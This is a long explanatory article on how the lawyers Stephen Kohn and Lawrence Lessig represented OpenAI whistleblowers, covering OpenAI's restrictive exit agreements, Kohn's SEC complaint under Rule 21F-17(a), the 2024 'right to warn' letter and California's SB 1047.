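# The lawyers for OpenAI's whistleblowers: Stephen Kohn and Lawrence Lessig

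## The agreements OpenAI staff had to sign, and the two lawyers who responded

In 2024 two American lawyers took on clients who were current or former employees of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The clients wanted to talk about how the company handled the dangers of its technology, but worried about what their contracts allowed. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, gave free legal help to people behind an open letter of June 2024. The letter called for a "right to warn", which would let AI company staff raise serious risks with boards, regulators, outside experts and, failing those, the public. In April 2025 Lessig also filed a court brief for twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

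Until May 2024, few people outside OpenAI knew how the exit agreement it gave departing employees tied together three ordinary things: a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a non-disparagement clause and vested equity. An NDA is a contract in which a person promises to keep certain information secret. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company. Vested equity means company shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned.

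### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI employees accepted a duty of confidentiality when they joined, and it outlasted their employment. When they left, the company presented them with a second document, a general release, which contained the terms that later caused the scandal.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote, quotes parts of the agreement. Departing staff promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. This promise had no end date. A separate clause required them to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Anyone who broke either promise faced "liability for all damages OpenAI might incur", with no cap. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*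 that the terms would have stopped people from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of publicly known facts.

People signed to protect their equity. Technology companies often pay a large part of an employee's compensation in shares, and staff tend to regard vested shares as already theirs, like last month's salary. But under OpenAI's papers, a departing employee who refused to sign could lose vested equity, or the ability to sell it, and the sums could run to millions of dollars. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Business Insider quoted from the original reporting, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

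The secrecy clause then hid the arrangement, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical had no criticism to make or had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traced the practice back to at least 2017 and estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. That number is a rough guess, because it comes from an incomplete list of former staff rather than a count of signatures. The equity threat was newer than the agreements. One former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, recalled having no equity to lose.

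The scope of the agreement is debatable. Scholl and his co-author at first read it as a ban on any act that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the relevant passage only stopped people from poaching the company's business relationships. The wording seems to support Hilton, since it lists employees, suppliers, vendors and investors with whom departing employees must not interfere. His point doesn't affect the ban on disparaging statements.

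Not everyone who signed felt gagged by the non-disparagement clause. A former employee who had gone on to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote under the same post that a strict reading of the clause had seemed too absurd to be what it meant, and that losing equity had never been a worry. This person thought other pressures, chiefly confidentiality, did more to keep researchers quiet. The duty of confidentiality already covered anything an employee had seen inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause only mattered for criticism based on public information. This distinction matters for what came afterwards, because a company can drop the non-disparagement clause and still hold former employees to confidentiality.

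### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked largely on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024, having come to think that the company was putting speed ahead of safety, and did not sign the exit agreement. His first public posts about leaving did not mention the agreement. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, he confirmed in a LessWrong comment on 11 May that he had refused to sign, and that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates of the equity's value ranged from $1.7 million to nearly $2 million. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He also said that the confidentiality duty from his hiring still applied.

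His refusal mattered beyond his own case because he had never promised to keep the exit terms secret. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the first detailed account of them. OpenAI told her that it would not take equity from people who declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

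Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation" and that it should never have been there. He said he was embarrassed, and Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, quoted him as writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

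Within days, leaked documents cast doubt on that last claim. On 22 May Vox published company papers that included incorporation documents from April 2023, which Business Insider noted Altman had signed. Gizmodo summarised the leak as showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that used equity as leverage over former employees. Altman may not have read every provision, but his signature makes "I did not know" much harder to accept. Nobody has disproved the other half of his statement, that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but a threat of this kind can work even if the company never carries it out.

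OpenAI backed down the next day. It told former employees in a message that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

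Former employees compared their release emails under the LessWrong post and found that the wording differed. Some were told that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while at least one was actually released, but only from the clauses on disparagement and on soliciting staff or business. The former employee at METR questioned whether such an email was binding, since the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. Another was unsure whether being free to criticise OpenAI included being free to mention that the clause had existed, and wrote to the company's HR department for permission to do so. By about the start of June, only five people had publicly reported being released.

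The confidentiality duties remained in force. In a podcast interview in June, Kokotajlo said they made it "tricky" to give details of what was going wrong at OpenAI. He had kept his right to criticize the company, but he still could not disclose much of the evidence for his criticism.

### Why the law offered little cover

The United States has no general statute protecting people who report danger at work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a patchwork in which each federal law covers particular workers or particular kinds of wrongdoing. Federal government employees have the broadest protection, because the law shields them when they report a "substantial and specific danger", even if nobody has broken a law. A few private-sector trades have similar protection, including railway workers who report hazardous conditions.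 Most private employees are protected only if they report a violation of the law. State law mostly follows the same pattern, though New York is an exception. California, where OpenAI is based, protects only disclosures about legal violations under its general whistleblower statute.

This fits AI poorly, since few laws governed the technology in 2024 and a company could take large risks without breaking any of them. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical case. A company finds in its own tests that users could get a new model to plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, it releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. It is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. If an employee quietly told a government agency and the company then fired them, the employee might well have no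 legal claim.

OpenAI's reversal was a promise by one company, and it did not change the law that had allowed the exit agreement. Another AI developer could still have offered its staff the same terms. Bullock and Arnold think a court might have refused to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, and the former employee at METR had received similar legal advice. But someone deciding whether to speak out has to weigh the cost of being sued as well as the odds of losing.

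Protection is stronger in some areas, including securities law. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. Kohn based his complaint on that kind of protection, while Lessig's clients wanted something that existing law did not provide.

### Stephen Kohn and Lawrence Lessig

Kohn is a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington law firm that specialises in whistleblower cases. He has represented only whistleblowers since 1984, according to the OECD's biography, *Stephen Kohn*. In 1988 he helped found the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group whose board he chairs without pay. His best-known result is probably the $104 million award for Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who reported on the Swiss bank UBS. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's profile, *Stephen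 M. Kohn*, he also wrote the first legal treatise on whistleblowing and helped draft parts of the main US whistleblower laws. The profile is promotional, and some of its superlatives deserve caution.

His record on restrictive NDAs is easier to check. By the firm's account, its campaign against them began in the late 1980s, when nuclear employers settled disputes with workers on condition that the workers stop raising safety concerns with regulators. The firm fought these settlements and says its work led to a nationwide ban on them in federal nuclear and environmental cases. In February 2014 it filed an SEC complaint for Harry Barko, a former employee of the defence contractor KBR, which had made staff sign confidentiality agreements that could keep them from reporting fraud. The SEC took action in April 2015, and KBR paid $130,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size, and agreed to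 stop. Husch Blackwell's *SEC Files First Whistleblower Protection Case Regarding Restrictive Language* (2015), a briefing by an unconnected law firm, called this the SEC's first enforcement action of its kind and urged employers to re-examine their own agreements.

In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn said that "one or more whistleblowers" had contacted his firm to ask whether OpenAI's NDAs were legal. The firm concluded that they were not, and filed with the SEC on behalf of one or more current or former employees. Kohn has kept their names confidential, and it is not publicly known whether any of them were also Lessig's clients.

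Lessig holds an endowed chair in law and leadership at Harvard. He taught earlier at Chicago and at Stanford, where he founded the Center for Internet and Society. He also founded Creative Commons, whose widely used licences let authors share copyrighted work. Creative Commons' *Lawrence Lessig* lists a clerkship with Justice Antonin Scalia at the Supreme Court and about a dozen books, including *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) and later work on money in American politics. Whistleblowing was not his main field, but he had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents about the harm its platform did.

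Kokotajlo recalled that Lessig approached him after the Vox story and offered his services for free. When others with similar worries contacted Kokotajlo, he passed on Lessig's name. About a week after the open letter, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees, up from ten when he wrote about the matter for CNN the week before. His clients and the letter's signatories only partly overlapped. Frazier, Lessig and Patja (2024) say in the podcast episode *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* that he represented some of the 13 signatories. Only 11 of the 13 came from OpenAI, so at least four of his 15 clients did not sign.

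Lessig thought the equity threat was legally weak. He argued that California treats vested options as wages, and that an employer cannot require a departing worker to sign a non-disparagement clause to receive wages already earned. On that view, Kokotajlo was entitled to keep his equity and voice his opinions unless he signed those rights away. Yet Lessig acknowledged that his clients still feared liability if they spoke. He said he was looking at "every legal option", including litigation and legislation.

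### Timeline

- 4 June 2024: thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the "right to warn" letter, with Lessig representing some of them.
- 1 July 2024: Kohn's firm, which has already filed its complaint on a date it has not made public, writes to the SEC's chair to press for an immediate investigation.
- 13 July 2024: the *Washington Post* reports on the complaint.
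- 1 August 2024: in a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asks whether OpenAI has changed its agreements and whether the SEC has investigated it.
- 11 April 2025: twelve former OpenAI employees file their brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*, as Fortune (2025) reported the same day.

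## Stephen Kohn's complaint to the securities regulator

In the summer of 2024, Kohn's firm filed a formal complaint with the SEC and attached copies of OpenAI's agreements. On 1 July, it wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, to press for an immediate investigation. The complaint probably dates from June, since ABC News' wire report *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described it as recently filed at the time of the letter.

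The *Washington Post* made the letter public on 13 July. Kohn's firm, KKC, said in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), that the newspaper got its copy from a congressional source. That source was probably Senator Grassley's office, which gave copies to the Associated Press and Reuters. Despite the press release's title, only the letter leaked, and the complaint and its exhibits remain confidential. Outsiders can test Kohn's legal reasoning, but apart from the exit papers that Vox published in May, they must largely trust his account of the contracts.

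### Four alleged violations of one rule

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17(a) in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis. The rule was still in force in June 2026, according to *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under the rule, "No person may take any action" to impede reports to the agency, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. There is an exception for some information covered by a lawyer's duty to a client.

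Kohn alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule in four ways.

OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The exit agreement barred disparaging statements to any third party, which on its face includes a regulator, and a report of fraud is disparaging almost by definition. An employee who took the wording literally would conclude that they could lose their equity and face unlimited damages for reporting to the SEC. The usual fix is a sentence stating that nothing in the contract restricts reports to regulators. Kohn cited the SEC's 2022 order against the security company Brink's as precedent.

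**Prior consent.** Employees allegedly needed OpenAI's permission before they gave confidential information to federal authorities. Such a rule lets the employer block a report and learn who planned to make it, which defeats the purpose of a system that accepts anonymous tips. The closest precedent is Kohn's own case against the contractor KBR. The SEC (2015) said KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign confidentiality statements that threatened them with discipline. The corrected statement, reproduced by the law firm Seyfarth, told employees that they didn't need permission from KBR's law department to report and didn't have to notify the company afterwards. Nicodemus reported in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that Kohn's clients also complained of a duty to notify OpenAI.

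OpenAI required staff to keep their agreements confidential. If a contract breaks Rule 21F-17(a), the contract is the evidence, so an employee who may not disclose its terms cannot safely show that evidence to the SEC. Kohn cited the case of J.P. Morgan, which paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements that made clients keep both the terms and the underlying facts confidential. His allegation seems sound if OpenAI's secrecy clause had no exception for regulators, but confirming that would require seeing the full contracts.

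**Waiver of awards.** The SEC pays people whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action. They receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects, according to *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reported that one person received more than $50 million in April 2026. Kohn alleged that OpenAI made employees waive these awards. Employees who sign such a waiver can still report, but they lose the reward Congress offered for taking that risk. The SEC has treated such waivers as an impediment to reporting since at least 2016, in cases against BlueLinx, Health Net, BlackRock and others, so this allegation has the longest line of precedents of any in the complaint.

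### What Kohn asked the SEC to do

Kohn asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract that contained an NDA and tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC. He also asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for all the improper agreements and direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" those agreements had created.

The request to notify employees had good precedent, since KBR had to contact everyone in the United States who had signed its confidentiality statement since August 2011. Such a notice would also have gone further than OpenAI's release emails of May 2024, which dealt with criticism of the company and left some recipients unsure what they were free to say. A regulator would find it harder to order a company to correct a culture of secrecy, and the letter gave little idea of how the SEC would measure success.

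Kohn said the complaint sought an investigation of both the NDAs and any underlying misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing". Nothing public shows what that misconduct might be or whether his clients described any.

The firm cited other laws too. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), published on a site that advertises Kohn's book, lists the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which shields people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. It also lists the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 but appears to mix up two of its provisions. The section number it gives is for a civil remedy, mainly for employees of publicly traded companies. Kohn's letter referred to the criminal provision, under which anyone who deliberately retaliates against a person for giving law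 enforcement truthful information about a federal offence faces up to ten years in prison. This provision isn't limited to securities offences, but it requires actual retaliation, and Kohn only asked the SEC to make sure that none had occurred.

### Why a securities rule could matter for AI safety

Kohn's public case was mostly about AI. He quoted OpenAI's own acknowledgement that the technology could pose "existential" risks, and argued that employees are best placed to notice danger early. Without them, he said, the government's ability to police the industry would suffer, "risking catastrophic disaster". He denied wanting to halt AI development: "You cannot build safe AGI in the dark." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

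A contract that stops employees from talking to any outsider also stops them from talking to the SEC, so it can break Rule 21F-17(a) even if the employee wanted to talk about AI safety, which is not itself a securities matter. A person worried about dangerous models could therefore use the rule to challenge the contract, and the corrected terms might let employees report more than securities violations. KBR, for example, had to tell employees that they could approach any government agency, including Congress and the Justice Department, about possible violations of federal law.

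Kohn also argued that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required agencies such as the SEC to use their existing powers against the technology's risks. This argument was weaker than his first because the order created no new securities rule, and it no longer applied after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Could OpenAI have escaped the rule?

The rule covers private companies, as OpenAI was in 2024, because its prohibition uses the words "no person". In September 2023 the SEC (2023) applied it to Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska that had made departing employees waive whistleblower awards. Monolith paid $225,000, and the SEC's regional director said that "both private and public companies" had to comply. Monolith had fewer than 250 employees, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted, so OpenAI was unlikely to be exempt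 because of its size.

The law firm Troutman (2023) noted that the SEC had not often charged private companies under the rule. Bishop's *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* observes that the rule's wording could seemingly apply to anyone, and its title expresses doubt that the SEC's authority reaches that far. OpenAI would be a poor test of that limit, though, because it raised money from investors and paid its staff partly in equity. It came closer to being the kind of company the SEC usually regulates in June 2026, when it confidentially filed plans for an initial public offering, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*.

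Altman said in his defence in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that helps little on the SEC's reading. The clearest example is *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer signed a waiver of whistleblower awards in return for severance pay. The SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the waiver or anyone had held back from reporting because of it, and the company had begun to phase out the wording before the SEC contacted it. The SEC still found a violation and imposed a $148,000 penalty.

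OpenAI's position looks similar to Foot Locker's, and in one respect worse. Foot Locker offered severance pay in exchange for a signature, while OpenAI's papers put at risk equity that people had already earned.

Any fine would probably have been trivial. *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, calculates that Foot Locker's penalty came to $1,000 per agreement and suggests that this might become a benchmark. If roughly 500 people signed OpenAI's exit agreement, the fine at that rate would be about $500,000, less than a third of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. The SEC can impose much larger fines, such as J.P. Morgan's $18 million, but that case involved a large bank and its clients.

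These precedents are all settlements. Monolith neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and the Foot Locker order states that its findings bind nobody else. The settlements show how the SEC reads its own rule, but its commissioners have not always agreed on the broad reading. In one case Ballard Spahr described, only a majority of them held that cutting off a whistleblower's access to files after the person had tipped off the SEC was an impediment. A company could ask a court for a narrower reading, but few would bother when settling costs so little.

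### Warnings the rule does not cover

The more serious weakness in Kohn's approach is that it does little for someone whose concern has nothing to do with investors. When it adopted the rules, the SEC (2011) explained that Dodd-Frank rewards information about violations of securities law and prohibits retaliation against people who report possible violations to the agency. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, a company releases a model that could help plan cyberattacks. An employee may have a securities case if the company misled investors about the test results. If it told investors nothing false or misleading, the employee probably cannot get an award or protection under this law.

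The broader wording that KBR had to adopt doesn't close this gap, because it also concerns violations of federal law or regulation. The rule doesn't cover warnings to anyone outside government either.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who withheld judgement on the firings because the facts were unclear. He said existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the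 government or raise the matter inside the company, but he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

If OpenAI's account is right, Kohn's complaint would not have protected the three researchers even if it had fully succeeded. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would be a commitment by the company rather than a legal right.

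Kohn's advice to AI workers fits these limits. He told them that the safest course was an anonymous, confidential complaint to the SEC or to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets and runs a similar programme. This advice is sensible for someone with evidence of fraud, but much less useful to someone who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous to release.

### OpenAI's reply and Grassley's questions

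OpenAI did not publicly contest the four allegations in detail. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the *Washington Post* that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, Legal Dive reported. The policy may well have done so, but that doesn't rebut the charge that the contracts took those rights away, because an employee with both documents would have to guess which one OpenAI would follow. A general right to report would not have resolved the fourth allegation either. Foot Locker's agreement expressly allowed employees to file charges with the SEC but still broke the rule because it made them give up the award.

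OpenAI's better argument was that it had made changes since May. Kohn's letter referred to the company's "prior" NDAs, and Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) quoted his request that the SEC review OpenAI's "current efforts" to comply. Kohn still wanted a penalty, to warn the rest of the industry. KBR had paid one even though it agreed to fix its wording.

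Grassley (2024) took the matter up with OpenAI directly. His staff asked the company for records on 19 and 29 July, and on 1 August he wrote to Altman with three questions, to be answered by 15 August:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
- How many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed it?
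- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

The second question directly addressed the prior-consent allegation. If employees had been asking permission, OpenAI would have records of the requests, and any refusal would be strong evidence for Kohn. The third asked OpenAI for information the SEC would not disclose. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reported that an agency representative had already declined to say whether any such complaint existed.

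### No public enforcement action

As of December 2026, no SEC enforcement action against OpenAI over its agreements was publicly known. Debevoise called the Foot Locker case the first settlement of its kind since January 2025, so the SEC published no such settlement with OpenAI in between.

The absence of a public case doesn't show what the SEC did with the complaint. The SEC may never have opened an investigation, it may have looked at the contracts and decided that OpenAI's changes were enough, or it may still be investigating. Even if Kohn's clients received an award, outsiders might not be able to tell, because the SEC's award orders name neither the whistleblower nor the company.

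The SEC's priorities have also changed since Kohn wrote to Gensler. Its current chair, Paul Atkins, has argued that the whistleblower programme creates "perverse incentives", according to *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), a hostile article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin. Jacobin also reported that the SEC made no awards in the first three months of its 2026 financial year. The award of more than $50 million in April shows that the programme still works. Debevoise expects the SEC to keep pursuing clear violations of Rule 21F-17(a), though less actively than before.

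These cases can be slow. KBR settled about fourteen months after Kohn's firm complained, and Foot Locker settled nearly two years after SEC staff first contacted it. By December 2026, 29 months had passed since the letter to Gensler. A settlement with OpenAI is still possible but looks less likely than it did in 2024.

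## Lawrence Lessig and the "right to warn" letter

Lessig's clients wanted protection for warnings about dangers that involve no illegal conduct. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the companies to let staff speak about such dangers.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at the company. The two signatories from outside OpenAI were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic, another leading AI developer. Nanda said he had no particular warning to give about either employer. He signed partly to show that the demand applied to every leading lab, according to a statement in *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi.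 Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell the public. Employees could tell outsiders, but their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to their employer. Whistleblower law offered little protection because it mostly covers reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

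The letter called for four promises from companies, not for a statute:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies or in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
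4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should try it first. Until then, they may go straight to the public.

William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI that February, explained the promises in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguished trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from the much larger body of other information a company keeps private. If managers said internally that they didn't care whether their AI made fair decisions, an employee could repeat that in public without helping any competitor, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement would forbid it.

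Saunders also wanted reports to reach the board and outside bodies at the same time. His example of a bad channel was a hotline to a single director, who could identify the caller and suppress an embarrassing complaint.

### Whom Lessig represented

The *New York Times* story on the letter, which the NZ Herald republished, implies that Lessig represented all thirteen signatories. The Lawfare podcast says he represented "some" of them, which is more likely to be right. His 15 clients were all former OpenAI employees, but only seven of the signatories were, so at least eight of his clients had not signed.

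Lessig's legal work was mostly private, and he declined to tell Gazetteer SF what he advised his clients about their liability. He hoped OpenAI would settle the matter without a lawsuit. He argued his clients' case publicly in interviews and in an article for CNN. His later court filing concerned a different dispute, over OpenAI's corporate structure.

### Lessig's argument

Lessig told the *New York Times* that employees were "an important line of safety defence" that would be shut down if they feared retribution. This argument is strongest where regulators know little. In 2024 no American agency routinely examined unreleased AI models the way aviation inspectors examine aircraft, so if a company's own tests went badly, its staff might be the only people who knew.

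According to thezvi's summary, the CNN article repeated the signatories' complaint that the law protects only reports of illegal acts. One solution is to protect warnings about dangers that are legal. Another is to regulate those dangers, so that ignoring them becomes illegal.

Lessig supported both. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (August 2024), he wrote that companies already claimed to have safety protocols, but whistleblowers had revealed that some did not follow them. A law could make the protocols compulsory and protect employees who exposed a breach.

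He was less definite about how far the right should extend. He urged companies to adopt the letter's pledge, which included a last-resort freedom to publish confidential information. The California bill he supported that summer was narrower, giving employees a right to report to state officials.

Kohn thought the signatories were too pessimistic about existing law. American employers can usually dismiss staff for any lawful reason, but courts in many states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. Kohn put the number at about 45, including California, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). He told TechTarget that an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact" should qualify for protection without proving a violation.

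He may be right, but this protection depends on persuading a judge after the dismissal, so it gives employees little assurance beforehand that they can speak safely. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told TechTarget that federal law would offer little protection unless the employee could fit the concern into an existing category, such as securities fraud.

### A dangerous but lawful release

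Suppose that in the summer of 2024 a safety tester at a California AI company finds that an unreleased model gives novices expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Her managers think the safeguards are good enough and schedule the launch, which no law forbids.

Her main protection would be section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of leading AI companies. It protects people who report violations of law to the government or inside the company. The tester has no violation to report, so the company could fire her even for telling a regulator. Unless the company had also misled investors, she would have to rely on Kohn's public policy exception.

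Under the letter's proposal, she would send her evidence anonymously to the board, a relevant regulator and an independent expert body. Saunders imagined a company policy that required a response within 30 days. If none came, she could talk to a reporter, disclosing as little confidential information as possible, and the company would have promised not to punish her. At a company with no such channel, she could go to a reporter immediately.

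The weak point is that all this depends on the company's promise. The tester would need to trust the company to keep its word when it had the most reason to break it.

### Objections from staff and commentators

The sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, in posts that thezvi reproduced. He agreed that whistleblower protections should exist, but thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He thought leaks from a leading lab could be dangerous. He also feared the letter would damage trust within teams, because product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later publish what they heard. In his view, AI companies had long tolerated public worry about catastrophe as long as nobody shared confidential information, and a right to discuss risks on those terms would have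 been enough.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues there had sought her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay or stop a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example shows that people can object to launches and still be included in discussions about them, but it doesn't show whether they would be included after taking a dispute to the press, which was Achiam's main worry.

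"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories wanted, since they limited the right to risk-related information and accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee who has lost an argument may sincerely think the process failed. Trade secrets also look less protected when disclosure is a last resort, because Saunders described the final promise as covering all confidential information related to a concern, and his definition of confidential information includes trade secrets. He acknowledged that the principles were not precise enough to serve as laws.

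The blogger thezvi supported the first three promises but thought the fourth would do more harm than good if companies adopted it in full. He distinguished being fired from losing equity or being sued, and said companies should at least not sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. His position seems easier to defend than the letter's fourth promise, because a company may reasonably stop trusting someone with its secrets but does not need the power to ruin them financially.

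OpenAI responded that it already had channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and was later told that the memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. His account is one side of the story, but it explains why the signatories wanted to be able to take concerns to someone outside the company.

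Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the letter for offering few specifics and saying little about what safe development would look like. Kokotajlo's one concrete allegation in the *New York Times* was that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in India without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Platformer accepted that confidentiality might have kept the signatories from saying more, but outsiders cannot check this.

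### What the companies did

Neither company responded by adopting the four promises. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google declined to comment. OpenAI had already promised in May to drop non-disparagement clauses, so that promise was not a result of the letter.

By August, OpenAI was telling reporters that the whistleblower policy it had cited in reply to Kohn covered reports to any national, federal, state or local government agency, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). This met part of the request for access to regulators, but the policy did not cover reports to independent experts or the public.

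### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, four months before the letter. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to adopt and follow safety protocols. The protocols were meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused more than $500 million in damage.

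Legislators expanded the bill's whistleblower protections after an Assembly committee recommended it in June. The Markup reported that employees would gain the right to tell the state's attorney general or labor commissioner about a model capable of causing critical harm. The safety tester in the example could have used that right.

The Markup noted that the committee's recommendation came shortly after the letter, but also after Vox's report on the exit agreements. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who led the committee, said she helped add the protections because industry insiders said they felt muzzled by punitive NDAs. The letter may therefore have had some influence, though the scandal over the exit agreements could have produced the same result without it.

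Lessig campaigned for the bill. On 7 August he joined three leading AI researchers in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which expressed particularly strong support for the whistleblower protections. In his article later that month, he answered some members of Congress who had called the risks hypothetical and complained that the bill ignored others, such as misinformation. He compared the second complaint to rejecting a wildfire law because it does not deal with floods. In September, employees of leading AI companies published their own statement of support, as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported.

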